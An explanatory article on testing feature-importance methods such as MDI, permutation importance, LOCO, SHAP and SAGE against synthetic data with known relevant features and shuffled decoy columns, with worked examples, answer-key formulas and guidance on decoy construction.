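# Testing feature-importance methods with known relevant features and permuted decoys

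## What the test measures and what "important" means

Feature-importance methods give each input, or feature, of a predictive model a number for how much it matters. A feature is usually one column of a data table, such as a patient's age or the day's temperature. Researchers and companies use these numbers to explain predictions, decide which measurements are worth collecting, and learn about the process that produced the data. Many methods exist, and they often give conflicting results.

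One way to test a method is to apply it to data for which the tester already knows the answer. For example, a table of several thousand patients might have four columns (cough, fever, fatigue and height), with fatigue correlated with fever. The test has five steps.

1. Generate the outcome. The tester computes a risk score for each patient from a chosen rule: 10 points for a cough, 80 more for a cough together with a fever, plus random noise. Cough and fever are the relevant features, because the rule uses them. Fatigue and height are irrelevant original features.
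2. Add decoys. The tester copies each column and shuffles the copy's values across the rows. A shuffled copy holds the same values as the original, but they no longer belong to the patients in whose rows they stand.
3. Train a model on few rows, say 50.
4. Compute an importance score for each of the eight columns.
5. Score the ranking, by checking how well the relevant features come out above the rest.

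Suppose the scores come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Column | Role | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| cough | relevant | 0.36 |
| fatigue | irrelevant original | 0.19 |
| fever | relevant | 0.17 |
| height | irrelevant original | 0.09 |
| shuffled height | decoy | 0.08 |
| shuffled fatigue | decoy | 0.05 |
| shuffled cough | decoy | 0.03 |
| shuffled fever | decoy | 0.03 |

Two relevant and six irrelevant columns make twelve pairs, and the relevant column scores higher in eleven of them, every pair except fever and fatigue. The recovery AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature scores above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so here it is 11/12, or about 0.92.

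Real data do not include the answer key needed for step five. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* with a public data set on bicycle rentals, covering 731 days and 12 features. A random forest explains 90% of the variance in daily rentals on test data, but two standard importance methods applied to that model rank the features differently. The model's predictions can be checked against the rentals recorded in held-out rows, but the rankings can't be checked this way because no row records the true importance of a feature such as humidity.

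Importance rankings also depend on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted three models to the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records on house values. The same importance method ranked a zoning variable highest for a linear regression with interactions, highway access and property tax highest for a neural network, and neighborhood status and room count highest for a random forest. All three models explained at least 80% of the variance on test data, so accuracy does not settle which ranking to believe.

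### Five importance methods

The rule for the risk score, without the noise, comes from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), which used it to compare importance methods. The rule is simple enough to work through by hand. If half the patients have a cough, half independently have a fever, and the other columns are left out, there are four equally common cases: a score of 0 with neither symptom, 0 with fever only, 10 with cough only, and 90 with both. The mean score is 25 and the variance is 1,425. The example also assumes that a model has learned the rule perfectly and that its errors are measured by squared error, the usual loss (penalty for a wrong prediction) when the outcome is a number.

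Mean decrease in impurity, or MDI, applies only to decision trees and their ensembles. A tree splits the rows in two by a threshold on one feature, splits each part again, and predicts the average outcome of the group in which a row ends up. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. Impurity, for a numerical outcome, is the variance within a group. MDI credits the drop in variance at each split to the feature that the tree split on:

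$$\mathrm{MDI}_j=\sum_{\text{splits } t \text{ on } j}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t)$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of rows that reach split $t$, $n$ is the number of rows in the tree's sample, and $\Delta(t)$ is the drop. A forest's MDI is the average over its trees. In the example, the tree splits first on cough, reducing the variance from 1,425 to 800, and then on fever, reducing it to zero. Cough therefore gets an importance of 625 and fever gets 800, although cough has the larger effect on the score. Without the 10 points for a cough, the tree would split on fever first and cough would get 800. Adding those points makes the outcome depend more on cough but lowers cough's importance. Lundberg and colleagues call this fault inconsistency.

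MDI can also give positive scores to columns of pure noise, a weakness that matters more in a test with decoys. This happens by chance, because the drop at a split is never negative and is measured on the same rows used to choose the split. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the bias is largest in deep trees with small leaves. If every feature is noise and the tree grows until each leaf holds one row, the MDI scores add up to the whole variance of the outcome in the sample. The paper's remedy is to compute MDI on the rows left out of each tree's sample.

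Permutation importance works for any model. The analyst trains the model once, records its loss, shuffles column $j$ in the evaluation data, and records the loss again:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big]$$

In this formula, $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $L$ is the loss, $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled column and $X_{-j}$ is the other columns. Shuffling the cough column gives half the patients the wrong value and raises the squared error from 0 to 2,050. Shuffling the fever column raises the error to 1,600.

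Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, removes the column and trains a second model without it:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\hat f(X))\big]$$

The best model without cough has an error of 1,025, and the best without fever has an error of 800. LOCO requires one extra training run per feature. It also gives a score near zero to both features in a redundant pair, since the model can use either one when the other is removed.

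SHAP starts from single predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. For one row, SHAP reveals the feature values one at a time and averages the model's prediction over the features still unknown. The SHAP value of feature $j$ is the change in this average when $j$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The values for a row add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. A patient with both cough and fever has a prediction of 90, and the average is 25. Cough accounts for 35 points of the difference and fever for 30.

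*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes combining these local values into a global score by averaging over all rows. The usual score is the mean of the absolute values, which here is 25 for cough and 20 for fever. This calculation does not use the true outcome, so if a model has learned noise, SHAP measures how much the noise influences its predictions.

SAGE applies the same averaging to accuracy. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, write $v_f(S)$ for the amount by which the model's loss falls, compared with always predicting the average, when only the features in the set $S$ are available. With $d$ features,

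$$\mathrm{SAGE}_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v_f(S\cup\{j\})-v_f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. In the example, cough alone is worth 625, fever alone 400, and the two together 1,425. Cough therefore adds 625 if it comes first and 1,025 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is the average, 825. Fever's is 600, and the two values add up to 1,425.

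| Method | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| MDI | 625 | 800 |
| Permutation importance | 2,050 | 1,600 |
| LOCO | 1,025 | 800 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 25 | 20 |
| SAGE | 825 | 600 |

The scales differ, which is one reason to score rankings and not raw values. Only MDI puts fever first.

SHAP and SAGE both average over the unknown features, which software can do in two ways. The conditional version draws the unknown values from rows whose known values are similar. The marginal version draws them from the whole table, ignoring correlations. This is easier, and the papers that introduced SHAP and SAGE both resort to it in practice. The choice matters for a column like fatigue. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proves that conditional SAGE can credit a feature the model never uses because it is correlated with one the model does use. Marginal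 SAGE gives such a feature no credit. A SAGE result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the software computed.

### Four meanings of importance in the population

Fatigue carries information about fever, but the rule does not use it, so whether fatigue deserves any credit depends on what "important" means. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, distinguish four meanings, all defined by the data-generating process and not by a fitted model. Let $v(S)$ be the reduction in loss, relative to the best constant prediction, that the best possible predictor achieves using the features in $S$. Under squared error, $v(S)$ equals the variance of the outcome's expected value given those features.

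- Structural importance is 1 if the best prediction from all features depends on feature $j$ in a way that the other features cannot reproduce, and 0 otherwise.
- Marginal importance is $v(\{j\})$, the value of the feature on its own.
- Conditional importance is $v(\text{all})-v(\text{all but } j)$, the value that the feature adds when all the others are already there.
- Shapley importance is the average gain from adding the feature, over all orders. It is the SAGE formula with $v$ in place of $v_f$.

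*Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) calls the conditional quantity the loss in "oracle predictiveness", where the oracle is the best possible predictor.

The last three coincide when the features are independent and their effects add up. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give a three-feature example in which they differ. Let $Z$ and $W$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome be their product plus noise, $Y=ZW+\varepsilon$. The third feature, $Q$, is a proxy for $Z$ that has correlation $\rho$ with it, where $-1<\rho<1$, and does not appear in the formula for $Y$.

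No single feature helps prediction on its own. The best prediction from $Z$ alone is $Z$ times the average of $W$, which is zero. The best predictions from $W$ alone and from $Q$ alone are also zero, so all three marginal values are zero. $Z$ and $W$ together predict everything predictable, so $v(\{Z,W\})=1$. With $W$ and the proxy $Q$, the best prediction is $\rho QW$, so $v(\{W,Q\})=\rho^2$. Removing $Z$ from the full set lowers $v$ by $1-\rho^2$, removing $W$ lowers it by 1, and removing $Q$ leaves it unchanged.

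For the Shapley values, $Q$ contributes only when $W$ has already been added and $Z$ has not. That happens in one of the six possible orders ($W$, $Q$, $Z$), so $Q$'s value is $\rho^2/6$. Counting orders in the same way gives the other two values.

| Target | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | $1-\rho^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | $1/2-\rho^2/3$ | $1/2+\rho^2/6$ | $\rho^2/6$ |
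| Conditional, $\rho=0.9$ | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, $\rho=0.9$ | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

A method that measured marginal importance without error would give all three features the same score. Its recovery AUROC against the structural column, with ties counted as one half, would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The low AUROC would result from checking the method against a key that defines importance differently, not from an error in the method.

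The sources disagree about the proxy, $Q$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen hold that $Q$ can rightly receive a share of the Shapley credit because it helps anyone who lacks $Z$. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* treats such credit as violating a minimal requirement. They define importance differently, and the sensible choice of definition depends on the decision being made. Marginal importance suits a search for one cheap measurement that predicts well by itself. Conditional importance suits a decision about whether to pay for one more measurement, and Shapley importance suits cases with several correlated measurements of the same thing.

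A test that labels features relevant or irrelevant is in effect using the structural definition of importance. The labels match that definition closely but not perfectly. If a table holds the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, neither column is structurally important, even when the rule uses one of them. Decoys don't have this problem, because a column that is independent of the outcome and of every other column has zero importance under all four definitions.

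### From the population to the estimate

A tester never observes a method working on the population. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen distinguish three quantities for each feature. Population importance, $\psi_j$, belongs to the data-generating process. Fitted-model importance, $\phi_j$, is what the method would report for the trained model, or for the set of models it trains, given unlimited evaluation data. The finite-sample estimate, $\hat\phi_j$, is the number that the software prints. The total error then splits in two:

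$$\psi_j-\hat\phi_j=\underbrace{(\psi_j-\phi_j)}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{(\phi_j-\hat\phi_j)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Model error occurs when a model is too rigid to represent the rule, or when a flexible model has too few training rows to learn it. Estimation error comes from the finite evaluation sample and from numerical shortcuts, such as sampling some of the feature orders in SAGE instead of using all of them. Shrinking the training set affects model error, while adding evaluation rows reduces only estimation error. A single test score combines both errors, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not measure them separately.

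Ewald and colleagues give an example of model error. They simulated 10,000 rows in which two features, $x_1$ and a nearly exact copy $x_2$, were unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions, trained on 7,000 of those rows, still contained the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$. On ordinary data the two parts cancel and the predictions are excellent. Permuting one column broke its link to the other, so the parts no longer cancelled and both features received high permutation importance. These scores correctly describe the model, which does use both columns, but they are wrong about the population, and more evaluation data would not fix that.

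The split is clearest when the method estimates the target it is scored against. With squared error, and as the fitted models approach the best possible predictors, LOCO converges to conditional importance, conditional SAGE to Shapley importance, and the score from a model trained on one feature alone to marginal importance. When features are correlated, MDI, permutation importance and averaged SHAP values do not converge to any of the four targets. If a tester scores them against one of the four, part of the "model error" comes from a mismatch of definitions.

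Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to a single model from its importance to a learner, meaning the training procedure as applied to fresh samples of a given size. Averaging scores over many small training sets measures importance to the learner, and a model trained on any one of those sets may behave quite differently.

### Shuffling before training and shuffling after it

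The test uses shuffled columns in two ways that are easy to confuse. A decoy is a shuffled copy of a column that the tester adds to the table before training. The original column stays in the table, and the model can learn that the decoy is useless. Permutation importance shuffles an existing column in the evaluation data after training, then runs the trained model on the result. The model may have to make predictions for combinations of values that were not in its training data.

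Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a table with columns for gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, so the importance score depends partly on the model's predictions for the pregnant men. Predicting outside the region that the training data cover is called extrapolation.

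They traced the mechanism in a simulation with two features of correlation 0.9 and an outcome equal to $x_1$ plus a little noise, which made $x_2$ irrelevant. The 200 training points lay along a diagonal band, while the shuffled points filled the whole square. A random forest came close to the true rule within the band. In the corners, which had no training points, some trees had split on $x_1$ and others on $x_2$, so changing $x_2$ there changed the prediction and made $x_2$ look more important than it was.

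More data does not reliably fix this. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) reports a simulation with 500 data sets at each sample size, from 500 to 3,000 rows, in which one feature had zero importance. When that feature had a correlation of 0.9 with another, permutation importance did not rank it last more often as the sample grew. The correlation did not affect a method that refits the model without the feature.

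Extrapolation distorts importance scores more for some models than for others. For the linear regression on the Boston Housing data, Borgonovo and colleagues found a permutation importance of about 220 for the zoning variable, more than twice the variance of the house values (about 84). When they shuffled only the part of the variable that the other features cannot predict, which keeps the new rows realistic, the importance fell to about 0.72. The random forest's scores changed much less. Extrapolation can also distort marginal SHAP. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax received a SHAP value of 448.

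Restricting the shuffle also changes what the score measures, and the true ranking can be disputed even when the rule is known. Hooker and Mentch built a linear rule with ten features, two of them correlated at 0.9, and took the coefficients as the true ranking. The correlated pair therefore tied with three other features that had the same coefficient. Borgonovo and colleagues reused the rule but based the true ranking on what each feature adds beyond the others. This lowers the importance of each correlated feature from 0.167 to 0.033, below that of a feature with half its coefficient. Random forests that ranked the pair above the three other features were wrong under both definitions. A plain linear model that ranked all five equally was right under the first definition but wrong under the second.

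Permutation importance shuffles each decoy a second time when applied to a table that contains decoys. This doesn't inflate the decoy's importance, because the decoy was already unrelated to the other columns and shuffling it again creates no impossible combinations. The inflation affects real columns that are correlated with other columns. Fatigue could overtake fever for this reason alone, while every decoy stayed near zero.

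## Choosing the data-generating process and computing the true answer

The test needs a table of features and a rule that turns each row into an outcome. The tester always supplies the rule, but the table can be synthetic or contain real records.

### Synthetic tables

The Friedman function is a long-standing example of a fully synthetic design. The statistician Jerome Friedman used it in 1991 to check whether a new regression method could find interactions, which are effects that depend on two or more features jointly. The version in mlbench, a package of benchmark problems for the programming language R, has ten independent inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Five of them enter the formula:

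$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5+\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 by default. A 1983 version of the problem had only one unused input, and Friedman added four more to make the task harder.

Since the tester knows how the inputs are distributed, they can compute the true importances by integration. A uniform input on this range has a variance of 1/12, so the term $10x_4$ contributes 100/12, about 8.3, to the variance of $y$. Integrating the other terms in the same way gives these values for the marginal, Shapley and conditional targets.

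| Input | Marginal | Shapley | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$, each | 4.7 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| $x_3$ | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| $x_4$ | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| $x_5$ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The targets differ only for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which act through an interaction. The inputs $x_3$ and $x_5$ are nearly equal in importance, so swapping them is a smaller mistake than giving $x_3$ a score of zero. Linear regression tends to give $x_3$ a score of zero because the squared term falls and then rises symmetrically around 0.5, which leaves no overall slope.

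Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) argue for synthetic tables in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Their library, XAI-Bench, generates features from distributions such as the multivariate normal. Many checks on an importance method require the average prediction when only some features are known, which depends on how the unknown features vary given the known ones. A real table may have few or no rows with a particular combination of values, so estimates of this average can be very poor, whereas the tester can compute it exactly for a synthetic table. The tester can also change one property, such as the correlation between features, while holding everything else fixed. Liu and colleagues concede that a gap between synthetic and real data almost certainly remains.

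### Real tables with a simulated outcome

Instead of inventing the feature values, the tester can sample rows from a real table, keep their feature values as they are, and generate only the outcome from a chosen rule. Statisticians call this a plasmode simulation. It keeps the data structure realistic, but the rule is just as artificial as in a fully simulated dataset. *Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (2023) discusses the advantages and difficulties of both approaches without ranking one above the other. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) points out that the choice of rule is often arbitrary and that little research exists on how it affects the results.

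Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, used real tables to test MDI+. This variant of MDI adds the raw features to a random forest as linear terms and replaces the forest's simple averaging with a regularized regression. The four tables had between 41 and 1,000 features, and one recorded the activity of 1,000 genes in 472 cancer cell lines. In each of 50 repetitions, the researchers picked the relevant features at random and generated the outcome from one of four rules:

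- the sum of five features;
- three pairs of features, each pair adding 1 when both of its members are positive;
- three features plus three products of pairs;
- three features plus the three "both positive" pairs.

Each method's score was its AUROC for recovering the relevant features. MDI+ ranked the features most accurately across the simulations, often beating the next best method by more than 10%, and its lead was largest when the outcome was noisy.

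The drawback of this realism is that columns of gene activity are correlated in ways the tester doesn't control, so some of the irrelevant original features are probably close proxies for relevant ones. Any credit they receive still counts as an error in the answer key. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen designed their own study in November 2026 and went back to synthetic tables, where they could set the correlations and compute graded importances exactly.

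Liu and colleagues based synthetic data on a real data set about wine quality. They measured the correlations among its 11 features, drew synthetic wines from a normal distribution with the same correlations, and used a model fitted to the real wines to assign quality ratings. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the maximum difference), the synthetic features differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average, and the ratings differed by 0.23. The synthetic data keep the correlations but lose any skew or curved relationships between features. They also have no list of relevant features, because the ratings come from a fitted model, not a formula.

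### Settings the tester must fix

Adding relevant features makes the test harder if the total variance they explain stays the same. If the rule explains 80% of the outcome's variance and its features are independent and equally strong, each feature explains 40% when there are two but only 8% when there are ten, so a method can more easily mistake one of the ten for noise.

The shape of the response determines which models can learn the rule. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used four shapes. In the linear response, the signals add up. In the threshold response, a signal counts only when it is positive. The nonlinear response applies a different curve to each signal, such as a square or a sine wave. The interaction-only response adds up products of pairs of signals, with no separate term for any single feature.

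The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. A tester sets it by computing the variance of the noiseless outcome and scaling the noise to give the chosen ratio. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used a ratio of 4, so a perfect model would explain 80% of the variance. Agarwal and colleagues varied the ratio from 4 down to 0.11, where a perfect model would explain only 10%. They note that estimates of this share in genomics run from about 5% to 40%. The Friedman function with its default noise has a ratio of about 24, so a good result on it is weak evidence of good performance on data this noisy.

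Correlation needs to vary too, because it can change which features a method gets wrong. In a separate simulation, Agarwal and colleagues generated 100 features, 50 correlated with one another and 50 independent of everything. Six of the correlated features were relevant. When the rule explained 10% of the variance and the correlation was high, MDI and SHAP ranked the irrelevant independent features above the relevant ones. Correlated features compete for the same splits in a tree, which leaves more splits for the independent features, and both methods computed their scores on the training rows.

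The relevant features should not always be in the same columns. Some methods give many features a score of exactly zero, and sorting software often leaves tied items in their original order. If the relevant features came first in the table, a method that scored every feature zero could appear to select them perfectly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen therefore reshuffle the features' positions in every repetition.

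### A linear case by hand

The simplest answer key records only which features the rule uses. This is enough to compute a recovery AUROC, but checking whether a method ranks strong features above weak ones requires a graded key.

An example is the rule $Y=2X_1+X_2+\varepsilon$, where the two features are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best prediction has a variance of 4 using $X_1$ alone, 1 using $X_2$ alone, and 5 using both. Each feature therefore adds the same variance whether it comes first or second, so the marginal, conditional and Shapley importances are all 4 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. Their ratio is 4 to 1, rather than 2 to 1 like the coefficients, because variance grows with the square of the coefficient. Noise with a variance of 1.25 would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.

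A correct score can have a different ratio from this one. If a model learns the rule perfectly, its mean absolute SHAP values have a ratio of 2 to 1. They rank the features correctly, but a tester who compared their magnitudes with the answer key would record an error.

If the features instead have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction from $X_2$ alone becomes $2X_2$, because $X_2$ now also carries information about $X_1$. The marginal importance of $X_2$ therefore rises from 1 to 4. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* gives a feature's conditional importance in a linear rule as its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. That part of the variance is 0.75 here.

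| Target, correlation 0.5 | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 6.25 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Shapley | 4.625 | 2.375 | 1.9 |
| Conditional | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |

Researchers disagree about whether importance should fall when features overlap, as it does in the conditional row. Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman regard the fall as a distortion and propose dividing it out, which would restore the values 4 and 1. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) likewise reports that most LOCO-based methods underestimate correlated features, and offers a method that first converts the features into independent ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* objects that this conversion can inflate the importance of irrelevant features, and argues that reducing the importance of overlapping features is sometimes desirable. For example, the number of rooms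 and the floor area of a house contain much of the same information. Reducing the importance of both makes sense for someone who wants to know what each measurement adds, but not for someone who only wants useful predictors. The tester therefore has to choose the target before computing the key.

### Signal, null, redundant and proxy features

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen built their tables so that these differences between targets would show up. Each feature has one of four roles. A signal is an input to the rule. A null is not an input and is independent of every other feature. A redundant feature is paired with a signal, and the rule uses the average of the two, so swapping them does not change the rule's output. A proxy is correlated with a signal but is not an input to the rule.

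Their ten-feature table has two signals, one redundant feature, one proxy and six nulls. Call the redundant pair $A_1$ and $A_2$, the other signal $B$ and its proxy $C$. The linear response is then

$$Y=\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}+B+\varepsilon$$

With a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, their formulas give the following answer key.

| Feature | Structural | Marginal | Shapley | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
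| $A_1$ | 1 | 0.903 | 0.475 | 0.048 |
| $A_2$ | 1 | 0.903 | 0.475 | 0.048 |
| $B$ (signal) | 1 | 1 | 0.595 | 0.190 |
| $C$ (proxy for $B$) | 0 | 0.810 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Each null | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true importance of the proxy $C$ is 0.81, 0.405 or 0, depending on which definition of importance a method targets. $C$ alone predicts most of what $B$ predicts but adds nothing once $B$ is available, so a single-feature score of about 0.8 and a LOCO score of about zero would both be correct. The redundant pair, $A_1$ and $A_2$, together account for nearly as much variance as $B$, but each has a conditional importance of only 0.048. On a small sample, even a method that correctly targets conditional importance could easily rank one of them below a null feature.

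Some testers choose the true values themselves instead of deriving them from a target. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) simulated an outcome that depends on one feature alone and gave that feature a true importance of 1. They also gave a second feature a true importance equal to its correlation with the first. None of the four targets gives this second value in general. In a linear rule, for example, the marginal target would give the square of the correlation and the conditional target zero.

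The importance values set as the true answer affect which scores look right. At a correlation of 0.9, a decision tree and a random forest both predicted the outcome with 100% accuracy. The tree assigned all the importance to the first feature, while the forest split it 0.61 to 0.39. Rescaled to add up to 1, the values set as true are 0.53 and 0.47, so the forest looks more correct than the tree, even though the tree used only the relevant feature.

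### Exact formulas and numerical approximation

Normally distributed features make exact keys possible for many nonlinear rules too. The key needs $v(S)$, the variance of the best prediction from the features in a set $S$. Let $T$ be a signal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let $t$ be the variance of the best prediction of $T$ itself from $S$. If $S$ contains $T$, then $t=1$. If it contains only a proxy with correlation $\rho$, then $t=\rho^2$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen derive the value of each kind of term from $t$:

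| Term in the rule | Value of $S$ for this term |
|---|---|
| $T$ | $t$ |
| $T^2$ | $2t^2$ |
| $\sin(2T)$ | $\tfrac12\left(e^{-4(1-t)}-e^{-4(1+t)}\right)$ |
| $T_1T_2$, independent signals | $t_1t_2$ |

In these formulas, a proxy's true value depends on the response as well as the target. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 recovers 81% of the variance of a linear term, but only 66% for a squared term and 47% for the sine term. Small differences between a signal and its proxy matter more when the response bends more sharply.

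Shapley importance averages over all subsets of features, and 50 features have more than $10^{15}$ subsets. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen avoid evaluating them all by making the terms of the rule independent of one another. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so they can compute the values for each term separately. No term involves more than four features, so an exact answer needs at most 16 subsets per term.

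For other rules and distributions, the tester can approximate $v(S)$ by simulation. For each of many rows, the tester keeps the features in $S$ fixed, draws the remaining features twice, independently, from their distribution given the fixed ones, and computes the noiseless outcome for both versions. The covariance between the paired outcomes estimates $v(S)$ because the two versions share only the features in $S$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used such paired draws to check their formulas. With a real table, the tester would first have to estimate how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate would carry over into the key.

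### Designs that decide the winner in advance

An additive linear rule favors linear methods because a linear regression can represent it with one coefficient per feature, while a tree has to approximate each slope with a series of steps. The elastic net is a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. In Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's study, it was far behind on the nonlinear and interaction-only responses but among the strongest methods on the linear one, so a tester who used only the linear response would have recommended it.

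In the earlier example of a pure interaction, $Y=ZW+\varepsilon$, neither $Z$ nor $W$ is correlated with the outcome, so a linear regression detects neither. Marginal importance is zero for every feature, so a method that scores each feature by how much it reduces the squared error on its own can't identify the right two, however much data it has. For this response, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen add up the absolute values of the estimated marginal importances and check how close the total is to zero, instead of scoring the marginal ranking.

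Small changes to the rule can remove this effect. The "both positive" pairs of Agarwal and colleagues are also interactions, but each feature is informative on its own. If the two features are independent and each is positive half the time, either one alone explains a third of the variance in whether both are positive. A method that screens features one by one can therefore succeed on this rule and fail on the product, although both rules test for interactions.

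Three of the four rules in the MDI+ simulations contain linear terms, which could favor MDI+ because it differs from ordinary MDI partly by adding linear terms. But MDI+ also led on the fourth rule, which has only "both positive" pairs and no linear terms, so the choice of rules is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. Readers can check this because the researchers reported results for each rule separately instead of only averaging over all four.

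The answer key can favor a method, just as the rule can. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) computed a key for a trained model instead of the data-generating process. Their tabular task had three features, each taking evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of sine curves exceeded 0.6. They trained a neural network on this task, then lowered one feature at a time by one step of 0.01 and took the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance for the row. The small step keeps the altered row within the range of the training data, which avoids extrapolation.

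On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the gradient method scored 0.98 against this key, and five other methods, including versions of SHAP and LIME, scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a feature. The key measures the change in output over a very small step, which is almost exactly the slope times the step, so the two measure nearly the same thing. SHAP, as configured here, instead compared each feature with a baseline value of zero. The tabular scores therefore mostly show which methods share the key's definition of importance, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current methods have significant limitations.

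Liu and colleagues found the same kind of dependence with a single neural network and several ways of judging the explanations. The breakDown method had the lowest correlation with the true Shapley values of the methods tested (−0.13), lower than random scores. It also had the highest score for monotonicity, which measures whether features ranked as more important change the prediction more when they are added in order. Liu and colleagues attribute the high monotonicity score to breakDown picking features greedily by their effect on the output, which is close to what monotonicity measures.

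## Building the decoys

Once the tester has a table of features and a generated outcome, building the decoys takes a few lines of code.

1. Copy every feature column, but not the outcome.
2. Shuffle the copies across the rows. Leave the original columns and the outcome in place.
3. Append the copies to the table and keep a list of which columns are decoys.
4. Put all the columns in random order under neutral names.
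5. Split the rows into a training part and an evaluation part.
6. Train the model on all the columns and compute an importance score for each.
7. Repeat from step 1 with a new shuffle.

Step 4 keeps tied scores from favoring the original columns, as they could if the decoys always stood last.

### What a shuffle keeps and destroys

In step 2, the tester can shuffle each copied column separately or apply the same shuffle to all of them. A table of four patients shows the difference (1 means the patient has the symptom).

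| Patient | Fever | Fatigue | Fever decoy | Fatigue decoy, own order | Fatigue decoy, same order as fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every decoy has two ones and two zeros, like its original, and none is correlated with either original column. The two decoys made with a shared row order agree with each other in every row, as fever and fatigue do, while the two made with separate row orders agree in only half the rows.

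| Kind of decoy | Distribution of each column | Correlation among decoys | Correlation with original features | Link to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies shuffled separately | kept | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |
| Copies shuffled by one row order | kept | kept | destroyed | destroyed |
| Independent random noise | only if the tester matches it | none | none | none |

None of these decoys is correlated with the original features. Knockoffs, which are harder to build, keep that correlation too.

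Correlation among the decoys matters because some importance methods score correlated columns differently even when all the columns are irrelevant. *ShadowVIMP* (Müller, Hornung and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation with 12 features, four of them strongly correlated, and an outcome that depended on none of them. The random forest's permutation importance was slightly too high for the four correlated features, and the bias grew when the score was divided by its standard error. Separately shuffled decoys would not share this bias, so correlated irrelevant features could outscore them. Müller and colleagues therefore shuffle whole rows. The bias can also run the other way. In the simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, MDI and SHAP favored independent irrelevant features over correlated relevant ones, and separately shuffled decoys resemble those independent features.

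Shuffling all the decoys by one row order makes each repetition less informative than separate shuffles would, because any chance alignment between that order and the outcome benefits correlated decoys together. A tester who wants several copies of the table also needs a new row order for each, or the copies will be identical.

Shuffling removes a decoy's link to the outcome only on average. Over all possible shuffles of $n$ rows, the correlation between a decoy and the outcome has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.03 for 1,000 rows but 0.14 for 50. In a small training set, some decoys will be mildly correlated with the outcome by chance, and a flexible model may use them.

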